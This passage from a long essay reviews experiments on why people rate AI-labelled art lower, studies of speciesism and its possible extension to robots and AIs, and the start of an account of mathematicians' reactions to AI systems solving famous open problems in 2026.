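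This design rules out the most obvious reason for preferring human art, that it is better, because everyone sees the same picture. The AI label may lower ratings or the human label may raise them, and researchers need a third group that sees no label to tell which. The label may also change several beliefs at once. Someone who learns that an AI made a picture may conclude that it took seconds and expresses nobody's feelings, and researchers can't tell from the ratings alone which belief affected the score. Swapping labels also can't show whether machines make good art. Testing that requires people to compare human and AI pictures without being told who or what made each one.

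### Chimpanzees and abstract painters

In the 1950s the zoologist Desmond Morris gave paint and paper to Congo, a young chimpanzee at London Zoo, who made about 400 drawings and paintings. High-end galleries have exhibited Congo's work and buyers have paid thousands of dollars for it, according to *Traces of Intentionality* (Straffon, Perea-García and colleagues, 2025). The buyers knew Congo was the painter, and that was surely part of the attraction, since few people would pay so much for the same brushstrokes by an unknown amateur.

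In 1964 a Swedish journalist, Åke Axelsson, tried the opposite. He hung four paintings by Peter, a chimpanzee from a nearby zoo, in a Gothenburg gallery and credited them to Pierre Brassau, supposedly an unknown French artist. One critic said that only an ape could have done the work, but most praised it. Rolf Anderberg wrote that Brassau painted with the delicacy of a ballet dancer, and after Axelsson revealed the hoax, he maintained that Brassau's was still the best painting in the show.

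This story is weak evidence that critics cannot tell art from scribble, though people often tell it to show that. Axelsson had picked the paintings he liked best, and nobody reviewed the same four under the name of a chimpanzee. Anderberg, at least, kept the same opinion when the label changed.

In 2011, Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner showed art students and other students pairs of similar-looking paintings, one by an abstract expressionist and one by a child or an animal. They asked which painting the students liked more and which was the better work. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had the labels swapped. The students chose the professional's painting more often than chance would predict, even when the label credited it to a child or an animal. They tended to explain those choices by what the artist had intended.

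Straffon and colleagues pointed out that these artists were famous and highly trained, so the students may have recognised skill rather than something common to human painting in general. The researchers compared paintings by chimpanzees with abstract paintings by adults who had no art training and had spent at most two minutes on each. Sixty-eight people sorted 20 pictures by whether a human or a chimpanzee had painted them, and got 69 per cent right, against 50 per cent for guessing. Half saw versions with the colours and texture evened out, because the chimpanzees had used oil paint and the humans watercolours. In a second study, people saw more balance and organisation in the human paintings, and preferred the pictures that seemed more intentional.

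### How large the penalty for AI is

Millet and colleagues published four experiments on AI art in 2023, with 1,708 participants. In the first, people judged two pieces of music, one credited to a human and the other to an AI. Machines had composed both, so a preference for the "human" piece could not come from a human composer's talent. Across the experiments, people who thought an AI had made a work found it less creative, felt less awe and liked it less. The difference was larger among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human.

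Millet and colleagues interpret this as people defending humankind against a rival. But they measured the belief about creativity and did not change it, and there is a simpler interpretation. Someone who thinks that only humans can create is bound to give an AI's music a low mark for creativity, whether or not they feel threatened.

Horton and colleagues (2023) ran six experiments on pictures, with 2,965 participants. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half of them labelled as AI-made. The label lowered the average rating by only 0.18 on a seven-point scale, though the effect was fairly consistent (Cohen's *d*, which compares a difference with the spread of scores, was 0.51). Ratings of how expensive and how skilful a picture seemed dropped more, by 0.45 and 0.30. More than 70 per cent of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

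In the second experiment, each person saw only one kind of label, or none. Pictures with an AI label still seemed cheaper and less skilful than pictures with no label, so the AI label itself lowered those ratings. But ratings of colour and complexity no longer differed reliably, which suggests that seeing both labels in turn had encouraged people to exaggerate the differences. The comparison can also help human artists. In three later experiments, people rated a painting credited to a human more highly just after seeing one credited to an AI than just after seeing another credited to a human.

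*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest series of experiments, 16 in all, in which 27,491 participants read a poem or story and were told that an AI or a person had written it. The AI label lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*. In the last experiment, the stories were prize-winners from a human writing competition, and saying that an AI had written them alone still lowered their appeal by 0.39. Saying that a person had written them with an AI lowered it by the same amount.

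The same three researchers had some trouble finding the effect at first. Their March 2023 paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, reported that disclosing the use of AI made no meaningful difference. Their later *Online Appendix* records further null results. In one experiment with 2,755 people, the label lowered enjoyment but not ratings of creativity or quality. In another, the researchers asked people whether they would give up a ten-cent bonus to read a second piece, and the label had no significant effect on their answer. This result deserves more attention than most null findings get because it tested what people would do, not how they rated the work.

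De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined earlier experiments on how people rate pictures credited to AI. He found a moderate penalty for meaning and interpretation (26 studies) and small penalties for emotion and liking (27 studies) and for basic visual qualities (six studies). The studies differed so much that he doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art. According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, the penalty was stronger among older participants, and stronger in online studies than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij also warned that many experimenters had described the AI as an artist working alone, although most artists don't use it that way.

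He thinks the resistance may fade, as resistance to photography did. The age difference fits that prediction, but it could also mean that people become less tolerant of AI art as they get older. Finding out which is right would require surveys that follow the same people for years.

### What people prefer when nobody tells them

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, asked readers to judge whether poems were written by well-known poets or by ChatGPT imitating them. Readers judged the AI's poems to be human-written more often than the real poets' poems. In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities. Those told that an AI was the author gave lower ratings on 13 of these qualities, regardless of who had written the poem, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Those told nothing about the author preferred the AI's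 poems.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed these ratings. Readers who weren't told who wrote the poems rated their quality on a seven-point scale, giving the AI's poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. The difference between the human and AI labels was 0.81, smaller than the AI's 1.12-point lead among these readers. The label effect probably reflects more than whether the poet was human, because the human label named a known poet.

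Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI's poems because they were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had doubted that chess needs general intelligence, replied with a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both sides could be right, since many people who don't read much poetry would prefer greeting-card verse to T. S. Eliot. But the experiment refutes the idea that human poems have a quality that ordinary readers can feel and machines cannot produce.

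The best blind evidence for pictures comes from a 2024 online quiz in which the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones humans had made. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60 per cent. The organiser made the quiz hard on purpose by leaving out AI pictures with obvious faults such as deformed hands.

Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had also named a favourite. They said that a human had made their favourite 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people said this of the same pictures only 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures. Opinions about AI art made less difference to what people chose than to what they believed about it:

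| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Took that AI-made favourite for human work |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative | 47% | 80% |
| Neutral | 55% | 69% |
| Most positive | 60% | 56% |

The people who disliked AI art most did slightly better than the others on the quiz overall, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. Part of the explanation is that most other people also thought their AI-made favourites looked human. Someone can dislike a kind of art in general and love one example of it, so they were not necessarily hypocrites. They gave their opinions after the quiz, and they were readers of one blog who had chosen to take it.

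Chen and colleagues consider two ways that liking a picture could be connected to believing a human made it. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, as the label experiments would lead us to expect. Or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that the picture has a mind behind it. We can't tell which from the quiz results, because people named their favourite after judging all the pictures. With the poems, readers gave their ratings first, and they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it for quality. That fits the second explanation, although readers may well have suspected whether the author was human before they rated the poem.

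### Rival explanations of the penalty

One explanation is that people mark AI work down to protect the belief that humans are unique. If so, the penalty should grow when the machine seems a stronger rival. Raj and colleagues had participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, AI's cognitive abilities, or quantum computing. The penalty was about the same in each group. In another experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty, but the increase did not recur when the experiment was repeated twice. In those repeats, which had about 1,800 participants in total, the researchers also measured how much people felt that AI threatened their identity, and this did not account for the penalty.

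Some people may still be defensive. Millet and colleagues' finding still needs explaining, and in the quiz the link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it was strongest among people who disliked AI art. But the link was about two thirds as strong among the people who admired AI art most, and they have little reason to protect art from machines.

A second possible reason is that people often value things more when they think someone worked hard on them, and an AI label makes a work seem quick. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, the label cut people's estimates of how long a painting took by 77 per cent, and their estimates of its price by 62 per cent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, changed the apparent effort by telling 60 Chinese students about "SuperPainter", an AI that supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. All the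 pictures in the study, including those credited to humans, were AI-generated. The students thought SuperPainter's pictures more creative and refined than those of an ordinary AI, but less so than those credited to humans. They did not like SuperPainter's pictures significantly more than the ordinary AI's.

The students also read that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan developing SuperPainter. That makes the program sound better as well as more hard-working, and either impression could explain the higher ratings.

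The explanation with the most statistical support is that an AI has no experience of its own to express. Geoffrey Jefferson made a similar demand in 1949, that a machine's sonnet should come from felt emotion. Whenever Raj and colleagues asked how authentic a piece of writing seemed, the answers accounted for the penalty. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of their paper, reports a total effect of the AI label of −0.327, of which −0.292 runs through authenticity, so the label made little difference among people who found a story equally authentic.

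This finding is less decisive than it sounds because the researchers did not vary authenticity. They asked participants about it after showing them the label, so calling a story inauthentic may be little more than another way of saying that a machine wrote it. Authenticity is also a broad idea that could cover effort or honesty as well as feeling.

A better test would vary how much a work depends on lived experience. A first-person story about regret should lose more from an AI label than a third-person one, because it is told as the writer's own experience, which an AI has not had. Raj and colleagues tried this twice and found at most a slight effect on enjoyment. They also compared stories about humans with stories about aliens. The AI label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less for the alien stories in the first experiment, but not in the second. Zhang and colleagues asked one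 group to think about the emotions in a painting and another to study its technique, but the instructions did not change what people attended to. Both groups paid more attention to emotion when the painting was credited to a human.

The penalty for joint work is also a problem for this explanation. A person who writes with an AI still has feelings to express, yet readers marked down joint stories as much as stories credited to AI alone. For paintings, Horton and colleagues found that joint work scored between human work and AI work. Perhaps readers distrust every sentence of a joint story because they cannot tell which ones the person wrote, but nobody has tested this.

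People may also assume that AI work is unoriginal or endlessly available. These experiments didn't test either assumption directly, but two results are relevant. Horton and colleagues told some participants that the paintings were physical canvases for sale in a private gallery, each with its own number. The AI label still lowered the price, even though there was only one of each canvas. The AI could paint many more like it, however, and whether such abundance reduces value is partly a question about markets. Zhang and colleagues asked students to rate possible uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. The AI label had no significant effect on ratings of novelty or usefulness. If people thought machines were incapable of new ideas in general, the novelty ratings should have fallen. But the evidence for no effect on novelty was weak, and the study had only 102 students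 in two groups, one of which saw no labels.

Worry about artists' jobs can affect what people choose. Zhang and colleagues asked 120 students to pick between paintings credited to a company's employees and paintings credited to an AI. Half read that the company wanted the AI to help its artists, and half read that the company would cut the artists' jobs if the AI did well. The second group chose the paintings credited to the AI much less often (*d* = 1.26 for preference), but they may have been trying to save the artists rather than judging the pictures. Both groups favoured the paintings credited to humans, so concern about jobs adds to the penalty but is not its only source. In most of Raj and colleagues' experiments, the supposed human author was a participant in an earlier study, whose livelihood was not at stake.

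Researchers need to vary the maker and the suspected cause independently to separate these explanations. To test effort, they could show four groups the same picture and tell each group that either a person or an AI had spent either ten minutes or ten weeks on it. If effort is the whole explanation, the two ten-week versions should get the same rating. If the human version is still rated higher, something else about the maker matters. Researchers could test concern about jobs in the same way, by telling some people that the picture was sold for charity and took no paid work away from anyone.

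### When a work's origin is part of its value

Caring about a work's origin is often reasonable, though many writers on this subject call the label effect a bias. Suppose you receive a letter of condolence from a friend and later learn that a program wrote it. The words have not changed, but you had mistakenly taken them as a sign that your friend had sat down and thought about you. Similarly, people can admit that a forged painting is beautiful and still want the original, because they value it partly as something a particular person did.

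Whether a lower rating is a mistake depends on what people are asked to judge. The maker's identity is relevant to how much skill went into a picture, but not to how bright its colours are, which viewers can see for themselves. De Rooij found the largest effect on judgements about meaning and skill, where origin plausibly matters, and a smaller effect on judgements about colour and shape, which is the clearest case of bias in the strict sense.

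This defence could excuse too much. A collector who paid less for paintings by women might also have said that the artist's sex was part of the work's value. To avoid this, anyone who appeals to origin has to say which feature of it matters and apply that standard consistently. If effort matters, a poem that a person dashed off in a minute should lose value too. If feeling matters, so should a song that a bored professional wrote to order, and a machine that really had feelings would deserve some credit. Someone who still preferred the human work when all these things were equal would be favouring humans simply for being human. That preference partly resembles speciesism, though it concerns admiration, not whose interests count.

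People also value origins other than human ones, as the buyers of paintings by Congo the chimpanzee showed. Valuing human origin doesn't enable people to recognise it. The quiz-takers who most disliked AI art were entitled to prefer pictures by people, but when their favourite picture was AI-made, they identified it as AI only one time in five.

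## Whether attitudes toward animals carry over to machines

People may put humans ahead of machines out of a habit they formed toward animals. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea and found only partial support for it. On this view, the same habit could lead someone to prefer a painting because a human made it and to think that a person's pain matters more than a pig's. The people who care least about animals should then also care least about robots, and whatever changes people's attitude toward one should change their attitude toward the other.

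### Measuring speciesism

Most research on the subject uses or adapts a questionnaire for measuring speciesism from *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018). People rate their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" and a statement that trading animals like possessions is acceptable. Agreement that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights is scored in reverse. The researchers left out statements that depended on beliefs about animals' intelligence, such as one saying that people may kill animals because animals are less intelligent, so the scale measures the entitlement claim separately from the superiority claim.

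The average speciesism score among 1,108 Americans was 3.64, slightly below the midpoint. People who answered again four weeks later gave much the same answers (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). Among 242 people who filled in questionnaires, speciesism also correlated with racism (0.32), sexism (0.41) and *social dominance orientation* (0.42), which is a preference for some groups to rank above others. When Caviola and colleagues controlled for social dominance, the link with racism disappeared and the link with sexism was about half as strong. They concluded that a liking for hierarchy drives several prejudices. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests a test. If the same liking for hierarchy lies behind attitudes to machines, social dominance should predict those attitudes too.

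In another study, 140 people divided 100 points between a charity for severely mentally disabled humans and one for chimpanzees, knowing that the researchers would donate real money in proportion. On average, they gave 72 points to the charity for humans. They rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent than the humans and about equally able to suffer. Their speciesism scores predicted how they divided the points even after the researchers accounted for these beliefs.

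### Choosing between a human and a cleverer chimpanzee

People may put humans first because humans usually have more capable minds than animals. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking 253 Americans whom they should save if a human and a chimpanzee had the same deadly disease and there was medicine for only one. Each patient had the mental capacities of an animal or a normal human, or capacities beyond any human's.

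| Who had the greater mental capacities | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Neither | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| The chimpanzee | 53% | 18% | 29% |

The researchers set the capacities themselves, so this is causal evidence that capacity matters to people. But even when the chimpanzee had the better mind, almost twice as many people still chose the human. In a companion study that used more realistic cases of chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans, participants were told that all of them could feel pain equally. Two thirds would save the less capable human over the more capable chimpanzee, and 14 per cent would do the opposite.

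Participants were responding to imaginary dilemmas, and some may have assumed that the human still had some mental quality that the description left out. Even so, the results count against the idea that people favour humans only because humans are the cleverest. If most people would save a human before a cleverer chimpanzee, they are unlikely to favour a machine over a human just because it is cleverer. The results don't show whether people are right to favour humans.

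Caviola and colleagues also found two ideas behind the preference. Many participants thought every species should put its own members first, so a chimpanzee should save a chimpanzee. Some thought humans are worth more, whoever is choosing. On either view, a human should save a human before a robot, but on the first, a robot would do nothing wrong by saving another robot.

### How the preference develops

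Children favour humans much less than adults do. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told 152 children aged six to ten and 155 adults, in the United States and Spain, that a magical snowfall had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, but that all of them could feel pain equally. The researchers then described two sinking boats and asked which one to save. They scored choosing the person as −1, choosing the monkey as +1, and "cannot decide" as 0.

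When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14, where negative scores favor the person. The Spanish averages were almost the same. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, adults still leaned slightly toward the person, but children in both countries leaned clearly toward the monkey (0.41 in the United States and 0.45 in Spain).

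The researchers conclude that speciesism strengthens as children grow up. That is plausible, but they compared children and adults at one time instead of following the same children into adulthood, so the difference may partly reflect generation. The difference was no longer significant when saving the person meant losing five monkeys. The study did not include robots, so it can't show whether children who are generous to monkeys are also generous to machines.

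### Robots described as indistinguishable from people

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of speciesism to machines. Most of its six studies used imaginary robots that look and act exactly like people, so the faults of present-day robots could not explain a low opinion of the imaginary ones.

In one study, 301 people judged a pharmacy worker from a photograph. Some read that the photograph showed a woman, and others read that the same photograph showed an advanced robot. A third group saw a real robot called Erica. People rated how far the worker seemed to have consciousness and a soul on a scale from 0 to 10. The woman scored 8.6, the supposed robot 1.7 and Erica 0.9. Looking human raised a robot's scores more for customers' comfort than for consciousness and a soul. People rated their comfort at shopping there at 9.1 with the woman, 5.4 with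 the supposed robot and 3.9 with Erica.

Participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions, so the word "robot" must have caused the lower ratings. De Freitas and colleagues propose that people deny robots these qualities because robots are not biological, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker. In their next study, 201 people rated a shop assistant on being a living, biological being, on qualities such as empathy and consciousness, and on the service she would provide. The robot scored lower on all three. The scores were consistent with a chain in which people see the robot as non-biological, therefore see it as mindless, and therefore have a worse opinion of its service. But the researchers varied only whether the assistant was a robot, so the evidence linking these three judgments is correlational. A robot made partly of living tissue would allow a better test, and the researchers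 mention such robots as a subject for future research.

One experiment did change what people believed about robot minds. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then wrote about why the argument was probably true. Those who heard that robots could be conscious were more comfortable with a robot in a shop (5.1 against 3.9) and more interested in one as a companion. They also felt more strongly that robots blurred the line between humans and machines. So people can feel that a robot threatens human distinctiveness and still prefer it to one without a mind. The writing exercise may have nudged people to answer consistently with what they had just written, but the result still shows that prejudice against robots is not immune to argument.

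Another study comes closest to testing whether speciesism itself affects how people judge robots. Two days before judging a shop worker, participants filled in a version of the speciesism scale with "robots" in place of "animals". High scorers, about two thirds of the 610 participants, rated the service of a humanlike robot lower than that of a human, while low scorers rated the two about the same. This pattern did not appear among people who first took the robot for a human and later learned that it was a robot. More importantly, the adapted scale measures attitudes toward robots, so the result shows only that people who value robots less in general also rate a particular robot lower, not that they value animals less.

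### Dangerous work and the meat paradox

Most people do not want to hurt animals, yet most of them eat meat. Psychologists call this the *meat paradox*, and one way to live with it is to believe that the animals don't suffer much. According to Caviola and colleagues (2018), people think that pigs, cows and chickens can suffer less than cats, dogs and horses, and they credit animals with less of a mind when they expect to eat meat soon. The difference between species is weak evidence that eating meat motivates these beliefs, because people might honestly believe that dogs feel more than chickens. De Freitas and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem by keeping the animal the same. People thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when the researchers had labelled them food animals.

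De Freitas and colleagues copied this approach in their sixth study. All 519 participants read about a robot that was physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans and watched a video in which it introduced itself. One group read nothing more, another read that the robots gradually wear out and die, and a third read that people send them into radioactive mines, where the damage kills them early. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, to what extent the robot could understand that it was being harmed, and how wrong it would be to harm or exploit it.

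| What people read about the robots | Understanding of harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47 | 51 |
| They wear out and die | 49 | 49 |
| Work in radioactive mines kills them early | 40 | 35 |

This is causal evidence that hearing about the mines lowered both ratings. The second group shows that mentioning death alone does not have this effect. People credited the robots in the mines with the least understanding of harm, even though those robots had the most need to understand it.

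The motive is less certain. De Freitas and colleagues think that people lowered their estimate of the robot's mind to avoid feeling bad about using it, but they did not measure bad feelings. The participants also gained nothing from the mines, whereas someone eating a steak benefits from the use of the animal. Moral concern was 16 points lower than in the first group, and in the researchers' analysis the lower estimate of the robot's understanding accounts for only about 4 of those points, so most of the fall must have another explanation. Perhaps people took the mines as a sign that society already treats these robots as expendable.

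The questions also differed slightly from those about meat. People judged whether the robot would understand damage and reflect on its own existence, not whether it would be in pain. This is still the best evidence that something carries over from animals to machines, because in both cases people gave lower ratings of the mind of an animal or robot after learning that humans were using it up.

### Whether the same people hold both attitudes

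Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 283 Americans about *substratism*, or prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material. Their questionnaire closely resembles the speciesism scale and includes the statement "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". They also measured more than a dozen other traits and tested how well each predicted people's views of AI. The figures below show roughly how strongly a trait is associated with each view, from −1 to 1, after controlling for traits entered earlier in the analysis or at the same time.

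| Trait | Excluding AIs from fair treatment | Seeing minds in future AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| Techno-animism (seeing something like life or spirit in technology) | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Being a science-fiction fan | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| Positive feelings about AI | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| A diet that restricts animal products | −0.04 | 0.08 |

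These findings are all correlational, so science fiction may make people more sympathetic to robots, or people who are already sympathetic may be drawn to it. The highest figure is also partly circular, since someone who says that AIs always count for less will tend to say that fairness does not apply to AIs.

The bottom two rows matter most here, and neither result is statistically significant. In the 2018 study, people who liked hierarchy tended to be more speciesist, but here a liking for hierarchy predicted almost nothing about AI. Its correlation with substratism was only 0.16, compared with 0.42 for speciesism. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that prejudice against machines may have separate psychological roots. However, few of their participants liked hierarchy at all (the average was 2.26 out of 7), and so little variation makes an effect hard to detect. People who avoided animal products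 were no more inclined than meat-eaters to include AIs. They did donate more when the researchers offered them the chance, but most donations went to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund.

Participants also placed a list of beings inside or outside their circle of moral concern. An exploratory statistical analysis then grouped the answers that tended to go together. Answers about chimpanzees and chickens were grouped with those about neighbours, refugees and charity workers, while answers about robots and AIs were grouped with those about apple trees and AI rights. A larger sample might produce different groups, but if concern for animals and concern for machines were a single attitude, answers about chickens and robots should have been more closely related.

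A more direct test would give the same people both the original speciesism scale and the robot version, to see whether their scores match. De Freitas and colleagues report using only the robot version, while Pauketat and Anthis report using only their questionnaire on substratism.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys show how common these attitudes are in the United States. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran the first in late 2021 with a nationally representative sample of 1,232 adults. About 75 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48 per cent that they belong in the moral circle. Two more surveys in 2023 brought the total to 3,500 responses (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). Although ChatGPT was released between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, only nine of the Sentience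 Institute's 93 comparisons between those years showed a significant change. People felt more threatened by AI and saw more mind in existing systems.

The latest wave, Sentience Institute's *AIMS survey 2024*, compared people recruited by the polling company Ipsos with users of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. Pauketat and Anthis recruited through Prolific, as did De Freitas and colleagues, so participants in both studies may have shown less moral concern for machines than Americans in general would.

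### Feeling without skill, and skill without feeling

The AIMS questions about respect and the moral circle concern *sentient* AIs, and many people doubt that any exist, so the comparison with animals starts to fail here. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported in *Science* that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency and experience, which Xu and colleagues later used. Other researchers have since found one dimension or three, but the distinction between thinking and feeling is enough to show the problem with the comparison.

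People credit animals with much more capacity to feel than intelligence. In the 2018 donation study, participants rated animals' capacity to suffer at 84 out of 100 and their intelligence at 40, while they rated humans at 97 and 88. By contrast, people readily accept that AIs solve problems but typically deny that they have emotions, according to the research that Pauketat and Anthis review. So people rank animals and machines below humans for opposite reasons. Proving a new theorem therefore wouldn't resolve people's main doubt about a machine, which is whether it has emotions.

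The capacity to feel also seems to matter more for moral concern than autonomy does. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous increased perceived threat more. Because the researchers varied the descriptions, this evidence is causal. People also care more about animals they think can suffer, though much of that evidence is correlational. People may therefore apply one rule to animals and machines, that whatever can suffer deserves moral concern, and reach different answers because they hold different beliefs about what can suffer.

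On that account, doubting a machine's sentience need not be a prejudice. A scream is better evidence of pain in a chimpanzee, whose brain resembles ours, than in a robot that someone may have built to scream. De Freitas and colleagues described the robot shop assistant as able to pass for human in looks, conversation and work, but did not say that it could feel anything. A participant who thought it was probably not conscious may have been making a reasonable estimate. The belief that only humans are creative, which went with harsher ratings of AI art in the experiments by Millet and colleagues, is also a belief about what machines can do. Someone who would give a robot full weight once convinced that it suffers is not doing anything comparable to speciesism.

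De Freitas and colleagues reply that people accept a claim of consciousness from a biological being but reject the same claim from a silicon one that behaves identically. That is true, but biology can be evidence that a being has feelings without being the reason those feelings matter. The studies with chimpanzees and monkeys are more convincing because the researchers told participants that the animals could feel pain as much as the humans could. Participants still put humans first, which a difference in the capacity for pain could not justify. In an equivalent study of robots, researchers would tell participants that a robot feels pain exactly as a person does, check that they accept this, and then ask whether they would save the robot or the person.

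The experiment with the mines is the hardest to explain as an honest judgment of fact, because the robot's body and behaviour were the same in every version and only its job changed. Changing the job lowered people's estimate of the robot's understanding by seven to nine points out of 100, whereas calling the pharmacy worker a "robot" lowered its ratings for consciousness and a soul by about seven points out of ten. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that convenience explains a small part of people's doubts about machine minds and that beliefs about what machines are explain much more.

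### Differences between cultures

Culture affects which animals people value. Caviola and colleagues (2018) note that Westerners treat dogs as family while some people in China eat them, that Hindus revere cows, and that Europeans ate horses for centuries before most of them stopped. The general preference for humans seems to vary less, at least within the West. Spanish and American adults answered the sinking-boat dilemmas similarly, despite bullfighting and the popularity of ham in Spain. Caviola and colleagues warn that people outside the West could answer very differently.

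People in some cultures may also be more willing to see minds in machines. De Freitas and colleagues point to Shinto, a Japanese religion whose followers may perceive souls in inanimate objects. Scholars have suggested that techno-animism in Japan grew out of Shinto beliefs and the building of humanlike robots. Pauketat and Anthis found that Americans with techno-animist beliefs showed more concern for AIs, but a correlation within one country cannot show that Japan and the United States differ.

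These traditions treat the line between humans and animals separately from the line between humans and machines. A person can revere cows without holding any particular view of robots, or sense a spirit in a robot and still eat fish. This is another reason to doubt that a single attitude explains both reactions, although these examples are weaker evidence than a survey of people in several countries about both animals and machines.

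## How mathematicians have responded to being outperformed

Research mathematicians earn most of their standing by proving new theorems. In 2026 AI systems overtook them at this, which makes mathematics the clearest case so far of a profession being outperformed at the skill people admired it for. Many mathematicians have written about being overtaken, and they disagree about what they have lost and what they can still take pride in.

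### The results of 2026

AI models were settling old problems well before the summer. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, lists one from May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which was about lists of polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. It held that if such a list passes a certain calculus test at every point, another list of polynomials can always reverse it. Claude found a list that passes the test but has no such reverse. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the counterexample was short enough to fit in a tweet.

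On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof shows that it need not, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents that worked on the problem. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.

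OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, probably no efficient method does even slightly better than the standard approximate ones.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis using the rule of thumb that a number *x* has roughly a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding these chances for every number from two to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, 129 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000.

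Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein ran his own check on university servers, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By the next day, all 175,187 files had passed, and a second, independently written checker had also found no errors.

More results followed in December. On the 2nd, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem by showing that some linear transformations of an infinite-dimensional space map no smaller subspace into itself, apart from the point zero. Two days later, six OpenAI papers disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be matched continuously, but not smoothly, with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

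Pagel counted how many famous open problems mathematicians solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 they solved about three a year, none with AI. In 2026 they solved 13, all with AI. The count is rough because she used Wikipedia's list of problems and added three results it did not yet include, but a few doubtful entries would not account for a jump of that size.

People still contributed to these results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, notes that the work on Navier–Stokes built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

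### What a theorem used to earn

Mathematicians gave credit mainly for being the first to prove something, and gave the most for solving problems that had defeated many others. Howlett writes that any one of the results mathematicians discussed at the July congress would, a few months earlier, have secured a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job.

Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that under the field's unwritten rules, definitions earned no credit, explaining other people's work counted against you, and the best jobs went to whoever had proved the hardest theorems. He thinks his own best work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal, because once he had them the theorems followed easily. But his reputation came from using one of the definitions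 to settle a well-known conjecture. He also once announced a theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a talk without writing out the proof. He now thinks this was a mistake, because claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

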